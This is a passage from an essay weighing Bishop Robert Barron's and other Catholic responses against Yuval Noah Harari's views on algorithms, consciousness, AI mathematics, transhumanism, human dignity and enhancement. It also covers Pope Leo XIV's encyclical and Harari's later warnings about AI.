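One can also doubt that organisms are algorithms without appealing to religion. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle argued that an object computes only if somebody interprets its states as symbols, so scientists can't discover computation in it as they discover its mass. He said that even the wall behind him was running a word processor, provided it was complicated enough and someone interpreted its states loosely enough.

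Harari's definition is open to this objection. If an algorithm is a methodical set of steps for solving problems and reaching decisions, then a river "solves" the problem of getting downhill and "decides" which side of a boulder to take, though nobody supposes that it calculates. When telephone exchanges were new, people compared the nervous system to one, and "organisms are algorithms" could come from the same habit of describing living things in terms of recent technology. The formula for the baboon's risk of death describes when the baboon is better off running, but saying that something in the baboon calculates the formula is a further claim.

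In some cases scientists have evidence for the further claim. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and recorded neurons whose firing rate rose as the evidence for one direction built up. This looks much like weighing data and stopping at a threshold. So "algorithm" can describe what scientists have found about a particular decision in a particular part of the brain. That is far from showing that the whole organism is an algorithm, and Harari supports the broader claim mostly by calling it the standard view.

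Searle's objection gives Barron no help with the soul. Searle thought that brains produce consciousness by ordinary biological means, much as stomachs digest.

Barron also uses consciousness against materialism. He and Vogt recorded *Mind, Meaning, and the Materialists*, a podcast episode of 4 December 2023, in response to Justin Brierley's book *The Surprising Rebirth of Belief in God*. Its longest chapter, at over five minutes, is on the problem that consciousness poses for materialism, and shorter ones are on determinism and on rationality and C. S. Lewis (Word on Fire, 2023). Lewis, the Christian writer, argued that if blind physical causes produce all our thoughts, we have no reason to trust any of them, including the thought that materialism is true. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, also a Catholic, objected in 1948 that a belief can have both physical causes and good grounds. Harari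 could add that natural selection removed baboons with badly mistaken beliefs about lions, though this gives us less reason to trust our beliefs about the nature of the mind.

The Society of Catholic Scientists' *Self-conscious A.I.?* finds signs of immateriality in conscious experience, and therefore in animals as well as humans. If that is correct, Harari's account fails even for the baboon's fear, which Aquinas was willing to attribute to the body.

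### Machines that prove theorems

By the autumn of 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs at the highest level of mathematics. This refutes one version of the triangle argument, which says that a machine will never do original abstract mathematics because it can't grasp universals.

Such proofs are as general as any about triangles, since a theorem about prime numbers covers every prime. At least for mathematics, they strengthen Harari's claim that non-organic algorithms will eventually be able to do what organic ones do. They also fit his prediction that intelligence would separate from consciousness. They don't prove that mathematicians are algorithms, because very different processes can produce the same theorem.

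They also don't settle whether a machine understands what it has proved. Followers of Aquinas can again reply that the symbols have meaning only because human readers give it to them. That reply works less well here than it did for the geometry book, which contains only what its author already understood. A machine that finds a new proof has discovered something no reader already understood, even if its symbols get their meaning from people.

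*Self-conscious A.I.?* adds to the difficulty for defenders of the triangle argument by saying that we need not postulate immaterial properties to explain what artificial intelligence is and does. If that covers finding a proof, it is hard to see why a human would need an immaterial intellect to find the same proof. Defenders of the argument therefore have to locate understanding in something other than finding the proof. In *Dignity vs. consciousness*, a Catholic response to the debate about AI published in November 2026, Sullivan writes that minds "not only process information, they grasp truth". The triangle argument now depends on what "grasp" adds to getting the answer right. Barron has made no known comment on whether machines understand.

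## 2024 to 2026: Barron on upgrading humans and on human dignity

On 31 May 2026 Fox News published *Pope Leo sees the AI age clearly*, an opinion piece in which Barron urges people to read a new encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching). He does not mention Harari or transhumanism in the piece.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) treats transhumanism and posthumanism as among the narratives underlying the new technology. He contrasts both with what he calls the authentic "more than human", which comes by divine grace. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo insists that he is not against technological progress. When he asks people to "disarm" AI, he means they should stop it from dominating humanity.

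The International Theological Commission, a body of Vatican theologians, had defined transhumanism and posthumanism in March in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). By its definitions, transhumanists are much like Harari's techno-humanists, while posthumanists doubt that there is a human form worth preserving and blur the boundary between people and machines, so they are closer to his dataists.

Barron leaves all this out because, he says, a brief article can't do justice to the pope's analysis. He concentrates on what AI is doing to people now. He follows Leo in contrasting two building projects from the Old Testament. The builders of the Tower of Babel ignored God and failed, while Nehemiah's people rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem together for God's glory. Barron thinks AI could become either kind of project. He approves of it as a tool for responsible people with a moral purpose, but worries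 about it "bending the properly human in the direction of the machine".

Barron never uses the word "soul" in the article, although Fox's headline has the pope warning that "we must save our souls". The dangers he lists are fairly worldly: people mistake having information for understanding, companies design devices to be addictive, and anyone with enough personal data can, in Leo's words, "profile, predict and influence behavior". The last of these is close to what Harari imagined Google doing with a marriage proposal. Barron's claim of a "tight correlation" between screen time and depression is less well supported. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being.

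Barron adds to Harari's worry about a useless class. Following Leo and John Paul II, he says that people discover and develop their abilities by working, so losing their jobs would harm them morally and spiritually. On that view, even a generous state income would not fully make up for the loss.

### Dignity that does not vary

Barron calls the nobility of the human being the "master motif" of the encyclical. He writes that humans are magnificent because God made them in his own image and, by becoming human in Christ, raised them to a share in divinity. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, concludes from this belief that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements.

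If that is right, no injury can lower a person's dignity and no upgrade can raise it. This is a good answer to Harari's fear that the rich will buy biological superiority. They might become cleverer and healthier than everyone else, but they would not have more dignity. The International Theological Commission applies the same principle to disability, which it regards as part of a disabled person's identity and a possible source of wisdom and beauty.

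Aquinas complicates the claim that dignity never varies, because he located the image of God mainly in the intellect, and intellects vary. He thought that even people without the use of reason have the image, though clouded, and that it is clearer in saints than in sinners. Catholics who make the claim therefore have to base dignity on the human nature that everyone shares, not on how well anyone exercises it.

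Equal dignity is also not an argument against upgrading itself. In Word on Fire's *The Dangers of Technodeterminism* (2024), a contributor claims that the drive to transcend human limits suggests dignity depends on enhancement. But someone can want a better memory without looking down on people who have a worse one. Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist philosopher, argued in 2005 that upgraded and ordinary humans could both have dignity.

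### Two ways to become a god

In *The Glory of God*, adapted from a talk to the Harvard Catholic Forum, Barron offers an alternative to upgrading humans. He quotes a saying of the Church Fathers that God became human so that humans might become God, and calls becoming God the ordinary goal of Christian life. Theologians call it deification. Dante coined a verb for it, *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, more than six centuries before the biologist Julian Huxley popularised "transhumanism".

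Harari says that upgraded humans would resemble Greek gods or Hindu devas, with "foibles, kinks and limitations", and not the omnipotent God of the Bible. Rugani (2022) quotes this explanation in *Cur Homo Deus?*, a Catholic reply to the book, and complains that it redefines divinity, but Harari says openly that he is doing so. In Barron's terms, a human upgraded into a god like Zeus would still be a creature, just a more powerful one.

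Harari expects engineers to bring the change about, while Catholics believe God does it by grace, meaning help that nobody has earned, though people still have to respond freely. To explain why people can't manage alone, Rugani turns to Anselm of Canterbury, the eleventh-century theologian whose *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man") gave Rugani his title. Anselm argued that sinners owe God a debt they cannot repay and can't be perfectly happy while they owe it, so God became human to put things right. This argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't think they owe God anything, but it explains why Rugani thinks a drug could never produce real bliss. He sees the trouble as a damaged relationship with God, which people can't repair by adjusting their own brain chemistry.

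Rugani says Harari repeats the offence of Adam and Eve, who wanted to be like God. This charge is harder to make on Barron's account, because he denies that God competes with humans. If he is right, people who gain new powers take nothing away from God. Barron could still say they go wrong if they try to seize what they can only receive as a gift.

The contrast over the body is less simple than Catholic critics suggest. In *Homo Deus*, Harari describes three routes to godhood. Engineers might redesign living bodies, join them to machine parts, or build wholly inorganic beings, and only the last route abandons the body. Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, nevertheless accuses him of an "inhuman desire to abolish the human body". The accusation is odd because Harari practises Vipassana meditation, which Bentz himself discusses and which consists largely of observing bodily sensations.

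Christians expect God to raise their bodies from the dead. Augustine thought the risen would look about thirty and have no deformities, and Aquinas added that they would be unable to suffer and could move wherever they wished. Transhumanists hope for many of the same things. The Church evidently does not object to the hope of an ageless body in itself.

Barron and Harari differ most over what the change is for. Harari's future gods would have longer lives and steadier pleasures, and could "love, hate, create and destroy on a much grander scale", while Catholics hope for friendship with God. Barron's argument about restless desire applies here, since someone who lived for five hundred years would have more finite goods but still not an infinite one. A transhumanist could reply that five hundred years would also leave more time for friendship and prayer, which Barron's account doesn't rule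 out.

So deification gives believers a reason not to look to engineers for salvation. It doesn't tell them which upgrades to refuse.

### Two short boys

Doctors routinely alter the body, so Catholics can't simply say that people should leave it as it is. The International Theological Commission praises early diagnosis and better treatment, and defines enhancement as technology meant to improve human abilities "beyond what is considered normal or average".

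David Allen and Norman Fost showed in 1990 how hard that definition is to apply. They imagined two boys who will both grow to 160 centimetres without treatment. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and the other has very short parents. Hormone injections would count as healing for the first boy and as an upgrade for the second, even if both were equally unhappy about being short and gained the same height.

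Ageing is an even harder case, because clogged arteries are normal at 85 and cardiologists treat them anyway. If doctors learned to cure each disease of old age, they could achieve most of what transhumanists want without doing anything that looked like upgrading. Harari similarly says in *Homo Deus* that no clear line separates healing from upgrading.

The commission says that how far people may go depends on balancing what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible", which doesn't set a clear limit either. Its examples of enhancement include artificial fertilisation, which usually gives an infertile couple an ability that most couples have. The Church has other objections to the practice, but by the commission's own definition it often counts as healing.

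The commission does better when it looks at people's reasons. It criticises those who treat the body as a possession to remodel, or who want to escape the human condition because they resent it. This distinguishes a cataract operation from a tenth facelift. But a woman who takes a drug against ageing so that she can keep looking after her disabled son seems to resent nothing, and by this test her reason looks like a good one. A vague boundary can still be real, but a health service deciding whether to pay for the second boy's injections would need more guidance.

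### What an unbeliever can accept

In *Atheists and believers*, Shaw treats *Homo Deus* as an unintended illustration of how hard it is for the two groups to find a common language. They do have some language in common, though. Barron quotes a sentence from the encyclical that calls the human person "an end, not a means", which could come from Kant. The commission quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that people should act so that authentically human life can continue on earth, a rule Jonas did not base on revelation.

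Jürgen Habermas, who did not consider himself religious, argued on secular grounds against designing children. He thought parents who choose a child's genes to suit their own plans become co-authors of the child's life in a way the child can never undo, and so damage the equality between parent and child. He also described equal human dignity as a successful translation of the belief that humans are made in God's image. An atheist can therefore reach several of Barron's practical conclusions.

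Barron's alternative to upgrading is much harder to translate into secular terms. A Christian who turns down two hundred extra years of life expects something better after death, while an atheist expects nothing. To recommend the same choice to both, Barron would have to persuade the atheist that God exists or show that the extra years would be bad for people even if there is no God. He has argued for God's existence, but his account of deification contains no argument that longer lives would be bad in themselves.

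### Fairness to transhumanists and to Harari

Many transhumanists don't want to become gods. The National Catholic Register's *What is Transhumanism?* quotes the movement's FAQ on using "applied reason" to eliminate ageing and enhance human capacities. The theological commission calls the quest for immortality "both naive and arrogant". That description may fit some Silicon Valley investors, but not a researcher who wants fewer people to die of Alzheimer's.

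Other Catholics are more generous to transhumanists. Heatherington, in *Panelists*, quotes the priest Michael Baggot, who says transhumanists have an "acute sense of the consequences of sin" but have lost the rest of the story of salvation. The Word on Fire contributor calls relieving suffering a noble aim and says the Church supports medical efforts to do so, but also says that suffering can bring people closer to Christ. A transhumanist might ask why anyone should then relieve it. Catholics usually answer that pain is an evil and that people can grow by the way they bear the pain they cannot remove, which is consistent with removing as much as possible.

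Barron has not attacked transhumanists by name, so nobody can fairly accuse him of misrepresenting them.

Harari has more reason to complain about his Catholic readers. Rugani calls his story posthumanist and Bentz calls it transhumanist, and both treat him as an advocate. Bentz says that Harari wants nothing, including morality, to hold back the pursuit of perfection "even if it ultimately leads to our destruction". But the passage Bentz relies on is a gloomy prediction, in which Harari writes that these projects "might be a big mistake" and that people will probably attempt them anyway.

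Rugani's best objection is that Harari denies free will yet invites his readers to change the future. Harari could reply that the two are compatible because arguments are among the causes of what people do, even if their choices are determined. But he would then be admitting that people can respond to reasons, which is what many philosophers mean by freedom. Rugani is right that Harari should discuss this.

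### Harari's warnings since 2024

Harari sounds even less like a dataist in *Nexus* (2024), where he attacks the "naive view" that more information leads to truth and wisdom. He also discusses Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms, set to maximise engagement, spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the massacres of 2016 and 2017. Barron's complaint that people confuse information with understanding is close to Harari's argument in this book.

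Harari and Barron recommend different remedies. Harari trusts institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes, such as science, courts and a free press. He says the Catholic Church does this badly because it claims to be infallible. Barron trusts a truth that comes from God, but he does not defer to Pope Leo on everything. In the Fox article, he says Leo's description of just war theory as "outdated" puzzled him, and he argues that its criteria still apply.

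At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari rejected the idea that AI is a tool. He said that people decide whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is like a knife that can decide for itself. Barron still writes of AI as something that responsible agents can use well, though he fears it will come to dominate them. If Harari is right, users' good intentions will not be enough. Harari also predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, including law and the religions based on a holy book. He warned that people who define themselves by their ability to think in words will lose their sense of who they are, and he urged them to value feelings and wisdom that words cannot express.

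Harari asks people to value feelings above the intellect. Aquinas thought humans shared feelings with other animals, and he located the image of God in the intellect. Harari accepts that animals' feelings therefore matter too, and has called industrial farming one of the worst crimes in history. The theological commission also asks people to respect animals as sentient beings, but warns against treating them almost as persons. A patient who will never regain consciousness can no longer suffer, so Harari's test of whether a being can suffer gives no reason to protect her for her own sake, whereas Barron holds that she has the same dignity as anyone else.
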